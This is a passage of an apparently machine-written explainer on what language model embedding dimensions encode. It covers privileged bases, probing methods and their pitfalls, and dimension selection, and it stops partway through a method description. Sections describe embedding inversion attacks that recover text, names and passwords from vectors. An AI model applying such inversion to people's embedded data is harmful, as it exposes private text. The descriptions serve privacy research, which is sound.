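# Interpreting the information encoded in language model embedding dimensions

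## What is an embedding dimension, and what could it mean for one to carry information?

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a language model uses to represent a piece of text. The text may be a word, a token (a word or a fragment of one), a sentence or a whole document, and the list usually has several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Each position in the list is a dimension. A model with 768-dimensional embeddings assigns 768 numbers to every token. Whether one of these numbers records grammatical tense, another sentiment, and so on depends on the kind of embedding, how the model produced it, and what "records" means.

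### Three kinds of embedding

A static word embedding gives each word a single vector that stays the same in every context. Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods from the 2010s, learn this vector from the words that occur near the word in a large corpus. If the vector for "bank" begins 0.21, −0.47, 0.08, it begins that way in both "river bank" and "savings bank". Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* that such a vector summarizes every use of the word in the corpus, whatever the word meant each time.

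A hidden state is a vector for a single occurrence of a token. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, starts with a fixed vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, partly from other tokens in the text, and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. "Bank" therefore ends up with different hidden states after "river" and after "savings", even though it starts from the same token vector.

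A text embedding is one vector for a whole sentence or passage, and search engines use it to find passages similar to a query. Most models build it by pooling, which combines the hidden states x₁ to xₙ of the n tokens into a weighted sum α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, a 2025 survey, lists the common choices of weights: all the weight on the first token, equal weights of 1/n (mean pooling), or learned weights. If the two tokens of "dogs bark" have the hidden states (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, −0.2), mean pooling gives (0.3, 0.2).

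Real systems often add a step after pooling. Google's EmbeddingGemma (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) averages the 768-dimensional token vectors from its last layer, multiplies the average by a matrix that expands it to 3,072 numbers, and then multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to 768. The output has as many dimensions as the hidden states, but position 17 in the output has no particular connection to position 17 in the hidden states, because the matrices mix all the positions together. A finding about the dimensions of a model's hidden states therefore does not carry over to its text embeddings.

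### Dimensions, directions and MLP neurons

A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions. A vector's value along a direction is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying each of the vector's numbers by the matching weight and adding the results. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the vector (2, 1) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Each dimension is also a direction, with a weight of 1 at a single position and 0 everywhere else. A 768-dimensional space has 768 of these directions, called axes, and infinitely many others, so the direction along which a feature varies need not be an axis.

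An MLP neuron is different from a dimension of the hidden state. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP. The block multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, which in a small model may turn 768 numbers into 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each of the 3,072 separately, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the MLP neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for these values and calls the entries of any other vector "units" or "dimensions". Much of the literature uses the word more loosely, so a "tense neuron" or a "sentiment neuron" may be a position in the hidden state. For geometric reasons, evidence about a hidden-state position is weak evidence about an MLP neuron, and vice versa.

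### Why a dimension need not mean anything

Most uses of embeddings depend only on how vectors lie relative to each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Applying the same rotation to every vector means multiplying each by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ is the identity. This leaves dot products unchanged, because (Qu)ᵀ(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv. Lengths and cosines also stay the same, although every individual coordinate may change.

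For example, four words could be embedded in two dimensions, with dimension 1 positive for living things and dimension 2 positive for large ones. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves each point (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

| Word | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| elephant | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| pin | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| lorry | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |

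Before the rotation, the sign of dimension 1 separates the animals from the objects. Afterwards, the elephant and the pin both have 0 in that dimension, so it can't distinguish them. The sum of the two rotated coordinates still separates the groups, since it is 1.41 for the animals and −1.41 for the objects. The distinction now lies along a direction that combines both axes. The rotation leaves every similarity between words unchanged, so the mouse and the lorry are still exact opposites, and the mouse and the elephant are still at right angles.

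The same thing happens with real vectors. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, a 2024 paper on GloVe vectors, compares two rotated versions of the same space. "Ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine similarity of 0.485 in both. In one version, a single axis whose top words concern the spectrum contributes 0.296 of that total. In the other, the similarity is the sum of many small contributions, none nearly as large.

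Training does not determine the axes of static word vectors. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) explain why in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. Word2vec, GloVe and the older latent semantic analysis all fit a matrix of word vectors V and a matrix of context vectors U, and their objectives depend only on the product UV. For any invertible matrix C, UC⁻¹ and CV have the same product, so CV is as good a solution as V. Some of these alternatives stretch the space and change cosine similarities, but rotations change nothing that a similarity task could detect. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how stable such vectors are, notes that training therefore leaves the space in a random orientation.

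Transformers seem to allow the same freedom. Their layers take input from the residual stream and add output to it through matrices, so one could rotate the stream, counter-rotate every matrix, and have a model that computes the same function in different coordinates. In the Anthropic study *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) therefore expected any large feature to spread out, with roughly 1/√d of its size on each of d coordinates. With 1,280 dimensions, that is about 3 per cent.

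### What can give the axes a special status

That expectation was wrong. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer had values far beyond the usual range. These outlier dimensions matter for compression and performance. A space has a privileged basis when its axes differ systematically from arbitrary directions. Three parts of a model could produce a privileged basis.

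Nonlinear functions are the clearest case, because they act on each number separately. The function that sets negative numbers to zero turns the mouse's (1, −1) into (1, 0). But it leaves the rotated mouse, (1.41, 0), unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1). The axes matter because the result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after the function. MLP neurons therefore have a privileged basis by construction, which gives more reason in advance to expect an individual neuron to mean something. No such function acts directly on the residual stream.

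Normalisation is a weaker candidate. Transformers rescale the hidden state before each block. LayerNorm, the common method, also takes two steps that depend on the axes. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor.

The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, is the least obvious of the three. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the error, and takes the same path however the coordinate axes are rotated. Adam, the standard choice for language models, divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the gradient is (3, 1), SGD moves three times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam's first step is about equal on both. If the axes were rotated so that one pointed along the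 gradient, Adam's first step would go straight down the slope instead.

To tell these explanations apart, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, which is high when a few values in a set are very large compared with the others and does not depend on a threshold for "extreme". If features lie along random directions, the coordinates of a hidden state should look like draws from a bell curve, whose kurtosis is 3. The kurtosis of the model's hidden states was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has a single scale for all dimensions did not remove the extreme values. Rounding error also seemed an unlikely cause, since rotating the trained model's weights barely affected its loss. The team then trained new models with fixed random rotations at every point where a layer connects to the residual stream. These models performed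 as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their computing. This left Adam as the most likely cause, though the team did not conclude that it was responsible.

Later experiments swapped the optimiser. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, report kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for SGD in GPT-2 models.

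At larger scale, factors other than the optimiser also contribute. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with Muon, a newer optimiser that does not rescale weights one by one. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 when they changed only the optimiser to Muon, keeping Adam for the embedding layer. It dropped to 0.04 only when they also gave normalisation a single scale and added a learned matrix next to the embedding layer. So per-dimension scaling can sustain the effect once the optimiser contributes less, even though it did not appear to cause the effect in the Anthropic experiment. Most models in use probably have some privileged basis. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveys 28 top-scoring language models and finds that every disclosed optimiser is a variant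 of Adam or Muon, and that even the Muon models train some parameters with Adam.

These findings don't establish what the special axes mean, if anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the extreme dimensions are a by-product of the optimiser and match no feature of the text, since the same dimensions are extreme whatever the input. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for content more directly in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They paired each dimension of one model with the most similar dimension of another and checked how well the pairs agreed on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and in a separate set of models it grew during training. The best rotation they found did much better than the models' own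 axes, which is why they call the axes "partially canonical".

The model does not appear to need this partial order. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) prescribed a randomly drawn basis for the earlier layers of a 125-million-parameter transformer. The model adopted this basis, and its performance did not change.

### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

Statements that a dimension "encodes" something often conflate three claims: that one can read a property from the embedding, that the property is concentrated in a few dimensions, and that the model uses it. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

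The standard way to test whether information can be read from an embedding is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the embedding. If a probe trained on the hidden states of many verbs can tell past from present tense on verbs outside its training data, then the hidden states contain readable information about tense. Chersoni and colleagues caution that this evidence is indirect, because it shows what a classifier can extract from the vectors but not how the vectors encode it.

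Accuracy can also mislead. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found that their probe reached just over 65 per cent for Latin, averaged over grammatical attributes, which sounds respectable until one learns that always guessing the commonest value also scores 65 per cent. They preferred mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. For a property V and an embedding E it is

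I(V; E) = H(V) − H(V | E).

Here H(V) is the entropy of the property, −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), which measures the uncertainty about it before seeing the embedding, and H(V | E) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A yes/no property that splits the cases evenly has an entropy of 1 bit. One that is "yes" nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, so the embedding can provide at most 0.47 bits about it, however accurately it is predicted. For Latin, the estimated mutual information was close to zero.

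Half of the four words above are living things, so H(V) is 1 bit. Before the rotation, dimension 1 shows whether a word is a living thing, so it carries the full bit, and dimension 2 carries none. After the rotation, dimension 1 still gives the answer for the mouse and the lorry, but it leaves a 50% chance of either answer for the elephant and the pin. The remaining uncertainty is half a bit on average, so the mutual information is also half a bit. Dimension 2 now carries half a bit too, and the two dimensions together still carry 1 bit. Researchers can't compute H(V | E) exactly for real embeddings, so they estimate it from the errors of a probe, and a poor probe will make the information look smaller than it is.

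A probe on the whole vector therefore cannot show whether a property is concentrated in particular dimensions. That requires comparing subsets of dimensions, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call intrinsic probing. In BERT, a transformer from 2018, they found that two dimensions largely separate English past from present tense. They also found that across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 dimensions were enough, on average, to recover a reasonable share of the grammatical information they tested for.

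Training can also concentrate information in certain dimensions by design. EmbeddingGemma's training applies its main losses to the first 128, 256 and 512 dimensions and to all 768, so that users can shorten the vectors. Rotating the finished embeddings would preserve every similarity between full-length vectors but spoil the shortened ones.

A model may hold information that nothing downstream uses. Oskin gives an example. A transformer predicts the next token by comparing its final hidden state with one direction per vocabulary item, and any part of that state at right angles to all those directions has no effect on the prediction, though a probe could still read it. Researchers test for use by intervening, for example through ablation, which means removing or neutralising a dimension or direction, such as by setting it to zero or to its average, and seeing what changes in the output. For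 hidden states, the output is usually the model's next-token prediction. A static vector or a text embedding has no later layers of its own, so its "use" has to mean its effect on whatever system comes next, such as a search engine's ranking.

The result of an ablation also depends on what one removes. Suppose a system labels a word "living" when the sum of its two rotated coordinates is positive. Setting dimension 1 to its average, 0, still lets the system label the elephant and the pin correctly but leaves it no basis for labelling the mouse and the lorry. Neutralising the direction that sums the two coordinates makes it fail on all four. A researcher who tried only single dimensions would conclude that each matters somewhat and miss the one direction on which the system depends entirely.

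## What information does an embedding hold as a whole?

Researchers can test whether an embedding holds a property before asking which dimension holds it. Probing tests the whole vector for one chosen property at a time, while inversion attempts to reconstruct the original text from the whole vector. Both methods can overstate or understate how much information the embedding holds.

### How a probing experiment runs

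To test whether a model's hidden states contain each word's part of speech, a researcher can take sentences in which linguists have labeled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, run them through the model, and save each word's hidden state with its label. She then trains a linear probe to predict the labels from the hidden states. The model's weights stay frozen, so the labels cannot influence the embeddings. The probe multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix A with one row per label, adds a vector b, and chooses the label with the highest score in Ah + b. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new sentences and compares its accuracy with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label or training the same probe on random vectors.

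*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) ran this experiment on ELMo, a 2018 model that, like a transformer, gives a word a different vector in each context. With 45 labels and about 40,000 training sentences, a linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2 per cent accuracy.

### When the probe learns the task itself

That figure is weaker evidence about grammar than it seems. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the embedding of "walk" to "verb". Such a probe works like a lookup table. It needs the vector to identify the word, but not to represent the word's grammatical role.

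Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorisation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "walk" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

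| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. On a second task, finding the word each word attaches to grammatically, the probe did slightly better on the control (93.0) than on the real task (92.3). The ranking of layers also depended on the measure. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

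*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the answer to this problem, and in recent studies researchers adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes separate successful hidden states from failed ones. Success rates varied with a state's position, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

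Another way to check a probe is to compare it with a classifier that gets the text but not the hidden states. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes this comparison for probes that predict which capabilities a user's query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes got all three parts of the label right 60 per cent of the time. Classifiers that used the words, or a separate model's sentence embeddings, did so 36 to 39 per cent of the time.

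Selectivity also has a weakness, because control accuracy can depend on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. A high control score may therefore mean that the probe is powerful, or that the embeddings make words easy to tell apart.

### How much information, and how easy to read?

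Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes altogether. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a label T and an embedding R. A probe q provides a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

The last term is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. With two equally common labels, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.51 bits, so the information is at least 0.49 bits. A probe that gives it 0.9 raises the bound to 0.85 bits. Since a better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, one should use the best available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and finding the information in the embedding.

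Pimentel and colleagues measured how much a word's context adds. Their control function c replaces each contextual embedding R with a fixed vector for the word, and the gain in information about a linguistic property T is I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)). For part of speech, BERT's hidden states gave a higher estimate than the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, they gave a higher estimate in every language tested, but by at most 12 per cent. Most words seem to have the same part of speech in nearly every sentence, so part-of-speech tagging, the most popular probing task, is a poor test of what a contextual model adds.

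Their argument implies that an embedding can hold no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself, because processing data cannot add information to it. If every sentence gets a different embedding, no information is lost either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this property for decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. Under standard random initialisation and gradient descent, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same hidden state at their last token. The team also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical.

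Measured in bits, an embedding holds almost all the information in its input, much as an encrypted document holds the information in the original. Models and layers differ in how easily that information can be extracted. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring this by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. This number reflects both how good the probe becomes and how much effort that takes. A linear probe is a cruder test of the same thing, and when it fails, the property may still be present in a form the probe cannot read. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) points out that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property.

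### Reading human ratings from word vectors

Probes can predict numbers as well as labels. In 2016 Binder and colleagues published ratings of 535 English words on 65 features, each tied to a kind of experience that neuroscientists have linked to specialised processing in the brain. The features include colour, pain, taste, time, social interaction and fear. Participants rated how strongly they associated a word with each feature, from 0 to 6. "Dog" averages 5.4 for vision and 0.4 for cognition, while "love" averages 0.8 and 4.5.

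Chersoni and colleagues used regression to map embeddings onto these ratings. They held out one word at a time, fitted the mapping on the rest, and predicted the held-out word's 65 ratings from its embedding. They then ranked all 534 words by how similar their real ratings were to the prediction. With BERT vectors, the right word came first 30 per cent of the time and in the top ten 76 per cent of the time. The figures were 18 and 58 per cent for GloVe, and 23 and 74 per cent for a version of word2vec trained on grammatical relations instead of neighbouring words. With random vectors, the right word was in the top ten 1 per cent of the time.

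The mapping worked best for features related to cognition, causation and social life, and less well for most of the bodily senses. One likely reason, which Chersoni and colleagues take from earlier work, is that the models learn only from text, whereas people also learn about concrete things by seeing and touching them. Taste was an exception, but that domain has only one feature.

BERT might have done even better with vectors from a different layer. Chersoni and colleagues averaged BERT's output-layer vectors over 1,000 occurrences of each word, and later research suggests that the output layer is often not the best one for word meaning.

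### Where in the network each kind of information is easiest to read

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed every layer of ten transformers for 58 psycholinguistic features, including word frequency, concreteness, emotional tone and the age at which people learn a word. Five were decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and five were encoders, smaller models such as BERT that read the text on both sides of a word. For each feature and layer, a linear regression predicted the feature's values from the embeddings, using random sets of 4,000 words. The regression was scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Selectivity was this score minus the score of the same regression on shuffled values.

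Frequency and other facts about a word's use were easiest to read in earlier layers, while concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning were easiest in later ones. All ten models shared this order to some degree. Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the features by average depth in each model, and the rank correlation was above 0.3 for every pair of models and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same model type.

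The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any feature in any model. In decoders, the last fifth of the network contained fewer than 1 per cent of the best layers. For encoders, the result depends on the measure, with the last fifth containing 7 per cent of the best layers by selectivity but 30 per cent by plain R². The control regressions, on shuffled values, scored anywhere from −0.58 to −0.01, so a layer can gain selectivity because its control did badly. The evidence that the final layer is not the best is therefore much stronger for decoders.

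How the researcher obtains a word's embedding matters about as much as which model she uses. Tikhomirova and Wulff tried three methods:

- **Isolated:** the model receives the word alone.
- **Template:** the word appears in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- **Averaged:** the embedding is the mean over 50 sentences from a web corpus.

Adding context by either method made every feature more readable and raised median selectivity by 0.11. It also changed where features seemed to be located. Results for isolated words peaked sharply in later layers, whereas results for words in context stayed at 80 to 90 per cent of the maximum through much of the network. A study that used only isolated words could therefore report that a feature is confined to a narrow band of layers when it is readable in almost every layer.

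Linear probes can identify a word's grammatical form about equally well at every layer. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models in six languages for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and for its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. In English, linear probes identified inflection with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer. Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6 across models and languages. Lexeme accuracy started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, most steeply in Turkish, where it dropped from 0.95 to 0.25.

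The lexeme result is harder to interpret because selectivity stayed near zero throughout. This is partly because predicting lexemes is close to memorising a word list, which is what the control task requires. "Walked", for example, nearly always belongs to "walk". Li and Subramani add that there are far more lexemes than inflections and that most errors involve rare words, so the decline may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting lexemes. The decline still fits the finding that frequency is easiest to read early, since a word's frequency depends on which word it is.

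Their measurements also show that directions accounting for little of the variance can still encode grammar. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few directions accounted for nearly all the variation between hidden states. Outlier dimensions appeared in the same layers, reaching about 8,000 in one Qwen model. Inflection could still be read from the hidden states in those layers.

### Recovering the text from a text embedding

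A probe can find only the properties a researcher has chosen to label. Inversion can reveal others, because it tries to reconstruct the original input from the vector. Early attempts on text embeddings recovered 50 to 70 per cent of a sentence's words but not their order, according to the short history in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026).

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a method that can recover the exact text from an embedding. It requires many pairs of texts and embeddings for training, and the ability to embed new text with the target model. One language model writes a first guess at the text from the embedding, and the target model embeds that guess. A second language model then receives the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and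 writes a corrected guess. The embedding and correction steps repeat, bringing the guess's embedding closer to the target.

The attack's first guess at the text was never exactly right on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with the model GTR-base. After 50 rounds of correction, it recovered 41 per cent of the texts exactly, and 92 per cent when the search also kept several candidate texts at each round. The embeddings were of the same kind in all three cases, so the difference came entirely from the attack. A recovery rate, like a probe's score, is therefore a lower bound on the information the vector holds.

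Longer texts are much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, the same method recovered 61 per cent of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8 per cent of those averaging 81 tokens.

The recovered text includes details that have little to do with its general meaning. Vec2Text recovered 89 per cent of full names from embedded hospital notes, in which invented names had replaced the real ones, although it recovered only 26 per cent of the notes exactly. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results and tried the method on leaked passwords such as "lamborghin1". It recovered some of the hard ones too, so the embeddings must hold some information about spelling as well as meaning.

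*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) applied Vec2Text to two newer commercial models, with GTR-base for comparison. The test used 800 English texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | GTR-base (768 dimensions) | mistral-embed (1,024) | text-embedding-3-small (1,536) |
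|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate text at a time, so these rates do not show that newer embeddings leak less than the 2023 figure of 92 per cent suggests. The columns also do not show whether embeddings with more dimensions hold more text, because the three models differ in training and architecture too, and none appears at more than one size.

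The rows may also differ because some texts are easier to predict. Many of the health questions may follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of …", which a language model can complete once it has the topic. Elaasar and Lopes did not test their inverter with shuffled embeddings or with none at all, so we can't tell how much of each text came from the vector and how much from the patterns of English the inverter had learned. An exact match shows that the vector narrowed the possibilities enough for a language model to recover the text.

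A newer attack, described in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), recovers the key points of a text from its embedding without a separately trained inverter for each embedding model.

### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

A prompt can be recovered exactly from its hidden states in theory and, with enough access, in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues devised an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time. In a decoder, the first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then does the same for the second token, and so on. It recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from a small GPT-2 model, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

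The algorithm needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position, so it differs from methods that rebuild a passage from one text embedding. The proof implies that the last state alone identifies the whole prompt, but the paper leaves an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that state to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search, also on GPT-2, and examined where it fails. At its most thorough, the search recovered 97.5 per cent of 10-token prompts exactly. Most errors involved common function words, which have many close neighbours among the model's token vectors. The search recovered content words almost perfectly.

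### Why recovery says nothing about single dimensions

Even perfect recovery of the text would not reveal which dimension holds a name or a tense. Vec2Text first multiplies an embedding e by a learned matrix W. If every embedding were rotated by an orthogonal matrix Q, an inverter that used WQᵀ instead of W would produce exactly the same text, since WQᵀQe = We. Similarly, a linear probe with matrix A would give the same output if A were replaced with AQᵀ.

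Some attacks rely on this flexibility. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes one called ALGEN, in which the attacker trains a text generator on embeddings from a different model than the victim's. The attacker then uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a linear transformation that maps the victim's embeddings into the attacker's space. The generator can produce text from the mapped embeddings, even though it was trained on different dimensions from the victim's.

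## How are the dimensions that carry a grammatical property found?

To find which dimensions carry a property such as tense or number, researchers rank the dimensions or search for a small set from which a probe can predict the property, because a probe on the whole vector cannot identify them. Most work on these methods used models released before 2021.

### Ranking dimensions by a probe's weights

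Linguistic correlation analysis trains a linear probe on all the dimensions at once and ranks them by the weights it learns. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced the method on recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, which they had trained to translate or to predict the next word. Training chooses the weights θ, one for each pair of dimension and label, that make this sum as small as possible:

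−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ².

The first term measures the probe's errors. The λ₁ term pushes many weights to zero, which leaves fewer dimensions to consider. The λ₂ term spreads weight over dimensions that rise and fall together, whereas the λ₁ term alone might keep one and drop the rest. This combination of penalties is called elastic-net regularisation.

After training, Dalvi and colleagues sorted the dimensions for each label by absolute weight. To get one ranking for all parts of speech, they first took the top dimensions that made up a small share of each label's total weight. They then raised the share step by step and added new dimensions to the list as they appeared.

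They checked the ranking by setting most dimensions to zero and testing the probe again. On English parts of speech, the probe for one translation model scored 93.5 per cent with all the dimensions, 69.8 per cent with only the top tenth and 15.8 per cent with only the bottom tenth. But a new probe trained on the bottom tenth alone reached 80.6 per cent, against 89.1 per cent for one trained on the top tenth. The low-ranked dimensions therefore held plenty of information that the original probe made little use of. Even the score with all the dimensions is only 1.9 points higher than the score from giving each word its most common tag.

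Some of the top dimensions were easy to interpret. The ten words with the strongest values in dimension 1925 were nine names of months and "presidential". Another dimension had high positive values for present-tense verbs such as "supports" and high negative values for past forms such as "misappropriated".

For nouns, verbs and adjectives, several dozen dimensions each made up a quarter of the label's weight, while for months only a couple did. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Nouns activated 9,000 to 10,000 different features, while prepositions and similar words activated 5,000 to 6,500. Both results may partly reflect the variety of words in each class, since there are thousands of nouns but only twelve names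 of months.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to BERT and other pre-trained models. They joined the hidden states from all of BERT's layers into one vector of 9,984 dimensions, then looked for the fewest top-ranked dimensions that would let a retrained probe come within about half a percentage point of the accuracy of a probe using all of them. Part-of-speech tagging needed 400 dimensions, and supertagging, which labels each word with its role in the sentence's structure, needed 1,500. When they allowed a loss of two points, these numbers fell to 250 and 698, so the number of dimensions found to carry a property depends on how much loss of accuracy one accepts.

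Using fewer dimensions also made it harder for the probe to memorise words. For part of speech in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.5 with all the dimensions to 31.7 with the top 400.

### Why a large weight can mislead

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues object that such weights are sensitive to the scale of the dimensions, to correlations between them and to the penalties.

Scale is a problem because a dimension's contribution is its weight times its value. Suppose two dimensions separate past from present equally well, but one ranges from −10 to 10 and the other from −1 to 1. A weight of 0.2 on the wide dimension has the same effect as a weight of 2 on the narrow one, so a ranking by weight makes the narrow one look ten times as important. Penalties on large weights can cause the opposite error, because the probe may rely on the wide dimension and leave the narrow one with a weight near zero.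 Hidden states are prone to both errors because their outlier dimensions have extreme values. Rescaling every dimension to the same spread solves this problem, but not the problem of correlations between dimensions.

If two dimensions are exact copies, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. Weights of 2 and 0 work as well as 1 and 1. The λ₁ penalty is the same for both pairs, but the λ₂ penalty is 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so an elastic net divides the weight equally. With ten copies, each gets a tenth of the weight, and all ten may rank below a dimension that contains less information about tense than any one copy.

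### Searching for the best subset

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues judged sets of dimensions by how well a probe predicts the property from them. For a set C of at most k dimensions, they wanted

C* = argmax Σₙ log p(vₙ | h_C,ₙ).

Here vₙ is the correct value, such as "past", for the nth word in held-out data, and h_C,ₙ is that word's embedding reduced to the dimensions in C. The best set C is the one that lets the probe give the correct values the highest probability.

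There are about 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions, too many to try. A greedy search tries far fewer sets by finding the best single dimension, then the best one to add to it, and so on. But an ordinary probe must be retrained for each set, because the weights it learned for one set are not the best for another. The first step takes 768 trainings, the second takes 767, and all 50 steps together take 37,175. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate the total at about 50 × 768 = 38,400 trainings for one grammatical property.

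Their solution was a probe that needs fitting only once:

1. For each value of the property, collect the embeddings of the words that have it. Calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how closely each pair varies together. These define a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions.
2. Record how common each value is, p(v).
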